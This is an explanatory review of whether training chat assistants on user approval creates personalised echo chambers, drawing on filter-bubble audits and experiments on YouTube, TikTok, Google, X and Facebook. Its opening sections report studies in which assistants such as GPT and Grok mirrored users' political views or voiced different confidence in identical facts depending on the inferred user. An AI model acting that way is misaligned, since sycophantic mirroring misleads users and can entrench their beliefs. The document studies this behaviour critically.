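# Does optimising chat assistants for user approval produce personalised echo chambers?

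## What the question asks

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write text. Developers train these models partly on what people approve of. People tend to like agreement, so critics suspect that this training makes assistants strengthen whatever each user already believes.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested whether six assistants answer the same question about abortion differently for users with opposing views. The scripted users were identical except for their politics. Each one revealed a view in small talk, asked the question and pressed twice for a direct answer. OpenAI's GPT shifted towards the view of whichever user was asking, and Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative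 users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else, though it did not shift its answers towards their views. xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. All six systems agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but on climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position with every user.

GPT's answers on abortion are the clearest case of mirroring here, but they show only that two people read different answers. They don't show whether either reader would become more convinced, or whether training on approval caused the difference.

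### The terms

The worry about personalised echo chambers predates chat assistants. In 2011 the internet activist Eli Pariser warned in *The Filter Bubble* that personalised search engines and feeds create "a unique universe of information for all of us". A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by an algorithm that personalises content. In their encyclopedia entry *Filter bubbles*, Miotto, Wan and Votta (2025) note that empirical work has cast doubt on both the existence and the impact of such bubbles.

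An echo chamber is a setting in which a person mostly meets views that match and strengthen their own, whether the cause is friends, a newspaper or something else. Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose information that fits what they believe. Someone who reads only agreeable news may have chosen it, or may use a platform that hides the rest, and the two can look the same from outside. Writers on assistants sometimes fail to separate them. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) moves in one sentence from evidence that personalised models increase selective exposure to the possibility that they trap users in filter bubbles. That possibility needs its own evidence, because it concerns what a system leaves out rather than what users choose.

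Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate higher. In the standard version, as Timoneda describes it, the model writes between four and nine answers to each prompt and human annotators rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in place of the annotators, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. The raters are therefore often not the users. They may be paid annotators who apply a developer's written rules along with their own judgement, and some developers now have another language model do part of the rating.

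Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user beyond what the facts or merits warrant. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, meaning that the assistant validates a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. A simple count of agreements therefore overstates sycophancy, because it includes agreement with users who are right.

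### What studies call a filter bubble

Pariser's book used the phrase "filter bubble" for several worries, including fewer chance discoveries, stronger confirmation bias and news dominated by attention-grabbing stories, so researchers who wanted to test the idea had to decide what to measure. For a 2026 review, *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues searched the literature from 2011 to the end of 2024, found 116 relevant empirical papers and coded 40 of them in detail. They concluded that the papers measure three different things.

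Some researchers study narrowed exposure, which concerns what the system recommends. They might measure the range of topics and political positions in the recommendations of two news websites, but they don't examine the effect on readers. Others study narrowed behaviour, which means what people click on, watch or return to. They count a smaller range of consumed items as a bubble even if the system offered plenty of variety. A third group studies reinforced preferences, where the system strengthens or reshapes what the user wants or thinks over time.

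A finding about one of these cannot be assumed to hold for the others. For example, a narrow feed can leave opinions unchanged, and opinions can harden even when the feed is varied. Albert and colleagues think this helps explain why the literature contains such contrasting results.

The claim that assistants build personalised echo chambers requires that they reinforce users' preferences. Timoneda's comparison measures something close to narrowed exposure, since it records the systems' answers to scripted users, which had no beliefs to change. Mirrored answers are a necessary part of the claim, but the harm lies in belief reinforcement, where the system makes a belief the person already held more extreme or more certain.

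That definition is stricter than reinforced preferences in general, which include cases where no belief changes, such as a music service deepening a listener's taste for jazz. The causal condition is harder to meet. Albert and colleagues point out that a preference bubble, an echo chamber and selective exposure can all end in the same hardened opinions, and that they differ in whether the system or the user was mainly responsible. If a user's views would have hardened anyway, the hardening is not evidence that the assistant caused it. The effect also requires repeated exchanges, so a single question is not enough. Every study of reinforced preferences in Albert and colleagues' sample modelled repeated exchanges between user and system.

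### Selecting and writing

Much of the research on filter bubbles concerns feeds, which differ from assistants in ways that affect the argument. A feed's algorithm takes account of the user but chooses among items that already exist, whereas an assistant writes new text and can produce for one reader an argument that nobody has published.

A feed narrows what its users see by leaving out opposing articles. An assistant's answer can include an opposing fact and still be slanted, through its wording or the confidence it expresses in that fact. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of slant in conversations that ChatGPT and Grok held with a language model playing users of five political types. The two assistants expressed different confidence in identical facts and recommended different news sources depending on the politics they could infer. They also moved towards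 the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. However, the researchers had instructed the simulated users to persuade the assistant and to end the chat once they had succeeded or given up, so these users pressed harder than people who merely ask a question.

Feeds and assistants also differ in how they come to fit a person. A feed's operator records what each user clicks, watches or buys, and the system ranks the next items by that record, so in effect every user trains a separate filter. An assistant's developer usually pools the judgements of many people, trains one model on them and serves it to everyone, so one user's liking for an answer does not produce a private version of the model. Personalisation therefore has to come from the text the model receives, either what the user writes in the conversation or what the product has stored from earlier and inserts. Products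 now commonly do the second. MIT News reported in February 2026 that many of the latest models can remember details of past conversations or store user profiles. *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the product should by default have a "fairly center-of-the-road, middle stance", which users could then push a long way, towards "super woke" or conservative as they liked.

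Training on ratings pooled from many people could still produce an assistant that mirrors individual users. Suppose that half the annotators support gun control, half oppose it, and all of them reward answers they agree with. If the prompts give no hint of who is asking, the two groups' ratings conflict, and training favours an answer that both can tolerate. But if the prompts reveal the asker's view, a model can earn approval from both groups by agreeing with whatever view the prompt expresses. A model that has learned to do this can mirror a new user immediately, without any training on that user. Human ratings seem capable of teaching this behaviour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a match with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred.

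Where the model has no cue to the user's views, pooled training may instead make answers more alike. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of a language model. The same product could plausibly give bland answers to strangers and mirror the views of people who disclose them. The paper argues for training on individual preferences, within limits and with explicit requirements for diversity. If developers did this, assistants would become more like personalised feeds, and the risk of filter bubbles, which the paper acknowledges, would no longer depend only on cues in the text.

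Feeds and chat assistants can both form feedback loops with their users. Many of the studies in Albert and colleagues' review model a loop in which a person's clicks determine the next recommendations. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper about delusions in heavy chatbot users, calls the relation between a user and a feed largely unidirectional. It proposes that assistants add "bidirectional belief amplification", in which the user shapes the answers turn by turn and the answers shape the user. This overstates the difference, which is mostly one of speed and medium. A feed has to infer an opinion from behaviour, whereas an assistant can respond in words to a stated opinion within seconds.

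### The causal chain

Training on approval produces personalised echo chambers only if five conditions hold. First, the people who rate answers must favour agreement. Second, training must pass that preference on to the model. Third, the model's answers must shift towards each user's own views. Fourth, those answers must make users' beliefs more extreme or more certain. Fifth, the effect must build up with repeated use, without enough outside correction to cancel it. Any one of these conditions could fail even if the others held.

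Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because the user was right, so the more informative cases are those in which the user is wrong or has no support for a claim. If raters chose the correcting answer in these cases at least as often as the validating one, the argument would fail at its first step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and found that the preference for validation was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, leaned clearly towards validation, while annotators in a project called Community Alignment leaned slightly against it.

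Whether training passes the preference for agreement on to the model is a separate question, since a weak signal in the ratings could fade or grow. Comparing the model before and after training on approval would test this. If unwarranted agreement did not increase, or increased just as much when the ratings contained no preference for agreement, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the text the model first learned from or in the developer's instructions. Assistants might still be echo chambers in that case, but better ratings would not fix the problem.

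The condition that answers differ by user can be stated exactly. Timoneda writes a system's political behaviour as π(e, s, τ | u, t), where u is the political identity the system infers, t is the topic, e is whether the system engages with the question, s is the stance it takes, and τ is what it conveys indirectly, for instance in how it words a refusal. If π(e, s, τ | u, t) = π(e, s, τ | t) for every u, the system's political behaviour is not personalised. Average scores cannot establish whether this equality holds, because on a scale from 0 to 10, a system that refuses everyone and a system that gives liberals and conservatives opposite answers can both average 5.

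The answers must also shift towards the user's own views, and they may do so for some users only. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put the same survey questions to six models and varied only who claimed to be asking. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, that share rose by only 10 to 17 points, probably because the models' default answers already leaned left. A progressive user could therefore get consistently agreeable answers from a system that had adapted only a little. Those answers might well strengthen the user's beliefs, but mostly because of the system's default lean.

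Evidence about beliefs has to come from studying people. The natural test is to randomly assign them to an agreeable assistant or a neutral one and measure their views before and after. The link fails if the agreeable assistant leaves its users no more extreme and no more certain than the neutral one does. Researchers must measure each change relative to the person's starting view, because a liberal who moves left and a conservative who moves right by the same amount cancel out in a plain average. Showing that assistants can persuade people is not enough, because persuasion can also weaken existing beliefs. Timoneda cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with an AI system reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 20 percent. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which sycophantic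 advice left people more convinced that they were right, but the advice concerned personal relationships, where political loyalties may play little part.

The strongest warnings are about effects that accumulate over many conversations. Shomik Jain, who led research on long conversations at MIT and Penn State, told MIT News that people who begin to outsource their thinking to a model may end up in "an echo chamber that you can't escape". For that to happen, the effect of one conversation must last until the next, and friends, news and ordinary experience must fail to undo it. Evidence that the effects wear off between sessions would count against the claim. So would a trial in which the views of people who used an agreeable assistant for weeks drifted no further than those of people who used a neutral one. A study that ends after a single conversation cannot show whether a change lasts.

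## What feeds and search engines show different people

Researchers have looked for filter bubbles in feeds and search engines for over a decade, and two reviews of the results disagree. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a review of social science research with particular attention to Britain, found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, found that 76 of 129 studies supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 offered little or no support. They judged that the findings as a whole favour the echo chamber hypothesis.

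Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. The 76 supportive studies found clusters of like-minded users. Typically the researchers collected retweets, likes or follows from one platform, mapped who interacts with whom, and ran software that finds tightly connected groups. Such groups can form without help from the platform's algorithm. Hartmann and colleagues also use "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles, so their tally can't be used to determine whether algorithms are responsible.

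The Reuters Institute review defines an echo chamber more strictly, as an enclosed media space that amplifies messages and shields them from rebuttal. By that definition, data from a single platform can never establish one, because someone who sees only people who agree with them on Twitter may also watch the BBC. The review therefore relies mainly on surveys about all the news sources people use and studies that track their browsing across many sites. In most of the seven countries covered by a 2020 survey, around 5 percent of people used only news sources that lean one way. The United States was the main exception, at more than 10 percent. In every country, far more people read no online news than used only one side's outlets.

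The same review reports that people who reach news through search engines and social media usually get slightly more varied news than they would seek out themselves. This is partly because people seek out so little news. The median Briton uses one online news source a week, so a search result or a story in a feed easily adds a second. The finding is evidence against the idea that algorithms narrow the range of news people get. But two people with opposite politics may still see different things on the same feed, and to find out, researchers have to record what the platform shows each of them.

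### Scripted accounts

Researchers usually audit platforms with sock puppets, which are scripted accounts that stand in for a given kind of person. A script runs each new account through content of a known political slant, and the researchers record what the platform then recommends. Because they control everything the accounts do, differences between the recommendations to left-wing and right-wing puppets must come from the platform's response to that behaviour, apart from some random variation.

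Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, did this with 100,000 sock puppets. They first needed a slant for each video, and they got it from Twitter. For the users who had tweeted a video, they counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those users followed, and computed

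slant = (R − L) / (R + L),

which runs from −1 to +1. They divided the scale into five equal bands, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 videos from one band, for 30 seconds each. The script then recorded the puppet's YouTube homepage. Finally it started from one of the training videos and followed the "up next" recommendation for twenty steps, as autoplay would.

The recommendations followed the training. The first video on the homepage came from the puppet's own band 58 percent of the time for very-left puppets and 65.5 percent of the time for very-right ones. Of the eight videos visible without scrolling, 57 percent were left or very left for very-left puppets, and 69 percent were right or very right for very-right puppets. Videos from the other side still made up 23 percent of those shown to very-left puppets and 14 percent of those shown to very-right ones.

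Haroon and colleagues found less evidence for the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations grow more extreme as people keep watching. After twenty steps, very-right puppets got 37 percent more very-right videos than at the start, while the figure for very-left puppets was roughly stable. But the average slant of the congenial videos barely moved, from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from +0.77 to +0.79 on the right. Channels already listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never exceeded 2.5 percent of recommendations, but more than 32 percent of the puppets came across at least one, because even a small chance per video adds up over many videos.

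Other audits of YouTube have found different results. *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues ran 360 bots. Recommendations again matched each bot's assigned politics. But when the bots then kept watching the top video on their homepage, they drifted back to the centre, and those that started on the far right got there faster than those from the far left. The results may differ from Haroon's partly because Haroon's puppets followed the up-next video, while these bots followed the homepage. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) describes two earlier audits that also differed. One found that YouTube's channel recommendations led to extreme channels, and the other found that its video recommendations led away from them, towards mainstream news.

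TikTok is a useful comparison because its algorithm picks almost all the videos in its main feed, For You. *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323 audit experiments with accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia, which researchers seeded with Democratic or Republican videos. In the version that Nature published in 2026, Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than Democratic-seeded accounts did. This is a skew towards one party, which is different from giving each side its own bubble, and an audit can find either without the other.

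A sock-puppet audit may find no personalisation because the platform never registered the puppets' politics. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) checks for this separately. The researchers trained 25 puppets on paired channels, such as CNN and Fox News, and then looked at whether each puppet's recommendations had begun to lean the intended way. They requested the lists of recommendations directly from TikTok's servers without playing any videos, because TikTok videos start automatically and loading them could have changed the next recommendations.

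A harder problem is that scripted users don't choose videos as people do. Haroon's sock puppets watched only political videos of one slant, and had no reason to skip one out of boredom or follow a link from a friend. They also didn't subscribe to channels, which seems to matter. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* cites an audit of real users in which people with high racial resentment saw more extremist content, typically because they had subscribed to extremist channels. Sock puppets can show how a platform responds to a given pattern of behaviour, but not how common that pattern is or whether a person who behaved that way would have watched something milder without recommendations.

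### Replaying real viewing histories

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues set out to supply that missing comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They argue that a recommender makes someone's viewing more partisan only if the person would have watched less partisan videos without it. Sock-puppet audits record the recommendations but have no real person to compare them with. Studies that track volunteers' viewing record what people watched but not what the platform offered.

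A counterfactual bot is an automated account that copies a real user's history and then follows a fixed rule. The histories came from the media measurement company Nielsen, which recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers took the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos and cut their viewing into 24,871 stretches of 120 consecutive videos. Only about 1 percent of these stretches were mostly far-right content. Because the worry is largely about viewers of such content, the researchers oversampled them, ending up with 93 stretches from the far-right group and 32 from centrist viewers.

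For each stretch, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos in the original order, giving all four the same viewing history. One bot, the control, then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. Another always chose the top recommendation in the sidebar. The other two chose at random, one from the first 30 sidebar videos and the other from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers planned three runs per stretch because YouTube can recommend different videos to accounts with identical histories.

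They then subtracted the partisanship of what a rule-following bot watched from the partisanship of what the control watched:

preference = y(control) − y(algorithm).

The gap was positive for all three rules, meaning that people chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have served. In a regression that accounted for earlier viewing, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for random homepage videos. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos the person had already watched. It did not change over the 60 steps, which is evidence against a rabbit hole. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and when the bots for the heaviest far-right viewers also subscribed to those viewers' three most-watched channels.

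This can be reconciled with Haroon and colleagues' results, because a homepage can be two-thirds right-wing and still be milder than what a committed far-right viewer would pick from it. Haroon and colleagues compared puppets of different politics with one another, which shows that YouTube personalises. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the recommendations with the same person's choices, which helps show whether personalisation adds to existing partisanship. The second comparison matters more for a claim about echo chambers, and on YouTube it gave evidence against the algorithm being the main cause of that partisanship.

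The team also tested what happens when a viewer's tastes change. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within roughly 30 videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage also became moderate on average, but more slowly after the longer history, and it still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

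Hosseinmardi and colleagues list several limits. YouTube changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the results can't rule out problems with the earlier version. The data exclude viewing on phones, and the bots went through several months of viewing in two or three days. The scores apply to whole channels, so they don't capture differences between videos on the same channel.

Another limit is that the real people made their choices on a site that had been recommending videos to them all along, possibly for years. If those recommendations had helped form a taste for far-right content, the control bot would reproduce it and the calculation would count it as the user's own. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what the recommender adds over the next 60 videos, but weaker evidence about where the person's tastes came from.

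### Search results and search terms

A search engine gives its users more control than a feed, since nothing appears until they type something. Researchers can therefore compare what the engine returns with what people then do. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved every Google results page they saw. The study, which Nature published in 2023, ran during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. According to Northeastern University, where several of the researchers worked, the final analysis covered 102,114 search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020.

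The researchers scored news sites from −1, for sites that only Democrats in a large Twitter panel had shared, to +1 for sites that only Republicans had shared. They then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat at three points. The preprint gives these differences in score:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News results that they clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
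| All the news sites that they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups nearly the same mix of outlets, and the gap widened as people chose more for themselves. Even the small difference in results was partly due to what people searched for. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning results than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for search terms. Robertson and colleagues take these findings as a sign that Google Search had no filter bubble, but that some users still had something of an echo chamber. Unreliable news was rare, and about 12 percent of participants made 90 percent of all visits to unreliable sites in both years. Because the scores apply to whole sites, the method would miss Google showing two people different articles from the same newspaper.

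Accounting for the search terms treats them as the user's responsibility, which is reasonable for judging Google. But in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) draw on 21 studies with 9,906 participants to argue that a search engine that treats everyone alike can still return people's own opinions to them.

Researchers first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates, and had them write a search term for one of the topics. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 in another group, who searched for the health effects of a food or drink they had picked themselves. Only 8 percent of that group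 reported choosing a term to confirm their beliefs, so for most people the slant seems to have been unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's views afterwards differed in the direction of the term they had used. To test whether the wording alone caused this, the researchers showed another group the same balanced results about caffeine but let them believe the results came from one-sided searches, and the difference disappeared. Answers from ChatGPT 3.5 to one-sided questions also made opinions diverge, even though each answer acknowledged the opposing view. People changed their minds more readily when they used a search engine or chatbot that the researchers had built to return broader information.

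None of this requires personalisation, because anyone who typed the same words would have got much the same page. The effect is probably smaller in daily life than in these experiments, where every assigned term was one-sided. When people in the first study chose their own terms, most wrote neutral ones, and the share that leaned either way ranged from 9 percent for crime rates to 34 percent for the economic impact of the coronavirus. The experiments compared two randomly assigned groups, so they do not show that anyone became more convinced of what they already thought. They do show that a user's phrasing can narrow an answer even when the system knows nothing else about them. Personalisation may add to this narrowing. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) cited sources matching a user's party, which made them more like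 personalised feeds than search engines.

### Language models as rankers and auditors

The YouTube findings describe one company's ranking system and might not hold under a different one. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model reorders the sidebar. The study used real viewing histories of the same kind as in the counterfactual-bot study, split into 9,848 short sessions from 97 people. For each session, a model received summaries of the last ten videos the person had watched and of the 30 videos YouTube had recommended, then reordered the 30 to suit that person. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, and focused on people with right-leaning histories because there were too few left-leaning sessions.

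The researchers measured the probability that a video sharing the viewer's politics ranks above one that doesn't, so a score of 0.5 means politics makes no difference to the order. YouTube's order scored 0.50. The three language models, when told only to personalise the order, scored between 0.59 and 0.71. Two of them also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list, scoring 0.61 and 0.62 against YouTube's 0.48. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not, and the researchers could not determine why.

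A simpler program that ranked videos by how closely their text resembled the person's history also scored 0.69 on politics and 0.68 on problematic content, so the effect is not peculiar to language models. Partisans on each side use different words, so a system that matches the language of what someone has watched will tend to match their politics too. But topic can outweigh political side. In artificial sessions where the two favoured different videos, the models ranked videos on the same topic higher for abortion and immigration, even when those videos came from the opposing side. For elections, where the topic is less distinct, they tended to favour the viewer's side.

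When Ghasemian and colleagues instead told the models to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extreme content, the scores for problematic videos fell to between 0.24 and 0.43, below YouTube's own. The lists lost most of their gain in relevance but still matched the viewer's interests at least as well as YouTube's order did. All these scores concern the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already selected, so YouTube's 0.50 does not mean that the selection was politically balanced. Nobody in the study watched the reordered lists.

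Language models can also make sock puppets less mechanical. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) uses a model only to identify each video's topic and stance from its description, transcript and on-screen text, as part of predicting how the puppet would react. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) let a model choose the reaction itself. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. GPT-4o controlled the accounts by playing 14 invented people, whose backgrounds and politics came from census and survey data. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it.

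Each account divided its time between X's algorithmic For You feed and its Following feed, which lists posts in order of time. For each type of content the researchers calculated

amplification = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%.

Right-leaning posts made up 14.9 percent of X's Following feed, and the algorithmic feed raised their share by 23 percent, to about 18 percent. The increase was almost the same for left-leaning accounts (22 percent) as for right-leaning ones (25 percent). Left-leaning posts got no significant boost for anyone, and right-leaning accounts saw 17 percent fewer of them. The algorithm therefore gave right-leaning accounts a more one-sided feed and showed left-leaning accounts more posts they disagreed with. If each side had been in a filter bubble, both would have seen more of their own content. Left-leaning accounts also saw 80 percent more toxic posts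 in the algorithmic feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant change.

For You includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the effect of switching to a feed with a different pool of posts, not the effect of ranking alone. The accounts were also new, and the weeks after a presidential election are not typical. GPT-4o may not react to posts as the people it imitates would, and its instructions pushed it to respond to at least one post in every five. Morosini and colleagues accept this and argue that the agents only need to behave consistently, and realistically enough to trigger personalisation.

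Because GPT-4o behaved consistently, the researchers could run a test that would be very hard to do with people. They changed an account's apparent age, gender or location while GPT-4o kept playing the same persona. Averaged over all 14 personas, the changes had almost no reliable effect on what the algorithm added to the feed. However, statistical tests on the individual personas rejected the hypothesis that the changes had no effect. The same signal raised the share of some content for one kind of user and lowered it for another, so the effects largely cancelled out in the average.

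## Whether changing a feed changes beliefs

Audits can't show whether a feed changes anyone's mind, so researchers have also run randomised experiments. They have mostly measured people's positions on issues such as gun control and their affective polarisation, which means hostility towards the opposing party. Surveys often measure this hostility with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Many results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect.

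### Rigged recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, describe four experiments with 8,883 people on a website they built to look and work like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. The videos and recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers adjusted the mix so that some participants got balanced lists, with two videos from each side, and others got slanted lists, with three videos from the side of the one they had just watched and one from the other side. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Everyone answered questions twice, about a week before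 the session and immediately after it.

The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the estimated shifts were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had begun with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The fourth experiment tested for a rabbit-hole effect by showing people fixed sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and found no difference between the two.

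The opening video had a clearer effect than the recommendations. Among moderates with slanted lists, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that their surveys could have detected an effect of the algorithm. But the algorithmic treatment was much milder. A slanted list differed from a balanced one by one video in four, the average session lasted 23 minutes, and the recommendations did not depend on what a person had watched in the past.

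*Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (2025) reports a different result, using a working news recommender that selected articles by each user's political orientation and interest. Its experiments included 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, a version biased towards the user's own politics made moderates' political views more polarised, but not their feelings about opponents. This is some of the most direct support for the filter-bubble hypothesis, and like one of Liu's exceptions it concerns people who started near the middle. A balanced recommender is the obvious remedy, but its effects in Germany were mixed. Compared with a random selection of news, it made moderates less hostile to the other side and people with extreme views more hostile.

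### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

A field experiment is a randomised experiment on people using a system in ordinary life. Academics ran several with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. The most relevant to echo chambers is *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For about half of them, Facebook ranked posts lower in the feed if they came from friends, pages or groups that its software classified as sharing the user's politics. Such posts made up 36.2 percent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. Posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced more of them than posts from the other side did.

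Nyhan and colleagues had chosen eight main measures of attitudes in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None of them changed detectably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any measure. They also found no reliable effect in any of the subgroups they had planned to examine. The change did make people more likely to click on, like or share the agreeable posts they still saw.

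In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that listed posts from newest to oldest. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Over three months, their positions on issues and their feelings about the other party did not become significantly more or less polarised.

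This result is weaker evidence about filter bubbles than it may seem, because the chronological feed did not remove one. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary on the Meta studies, points to a finding in the paper's supplement that Facebook's algorithm showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, also object that Meta changed the algorithm during the experiment. The company introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election, which the original paper did not report. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Using other Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found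 that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds, but acknowledge that the periods don't match exactly and that there is more than one way to measure untrustworthy content.

Disclosure of the changes was also disputed. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta told the editor that it had been forthcoming.

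The emergency changes don't undo the random assignment, so the finding of no effect on attitudes still holds for the two feeds people used. But one of those feeds was partly an emergency version, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about Facebook's normal algorithm. Nyhan's experiment is less affected because both of its groups used the algorithmic feed and the changes presumably reached both.

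### Experiments without the platform's help

Researchers can change a feed without the platform's help by altering it in the user's browser. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month and had them install a browser extension. For one group, the extension spent two weeks playing videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab, so that YouTube's algorithm would add them to the user's history. YouTube then recommended more news, people watched more of it, and their political viewing became less one-sided, especially among conservatives. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which did not change what they watched. The additional news had no effect on affective polarisation, support for democratic norms or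 how well people judged true and false claims.

All of these experiments changed a feed's political slant or how it was sorted. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how much hostility people saw, in a study that *Science* published in 2025. During the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed an extension. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week either moving hostile posts far down people's feeds or adding hostile posts that fitted their politics. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

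People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on the 100-degree thermometer. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation. However, the 95 percent confidence intervals (0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer and 0.17 to 4.79 colder) nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience on X, so it is unlikely that they were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

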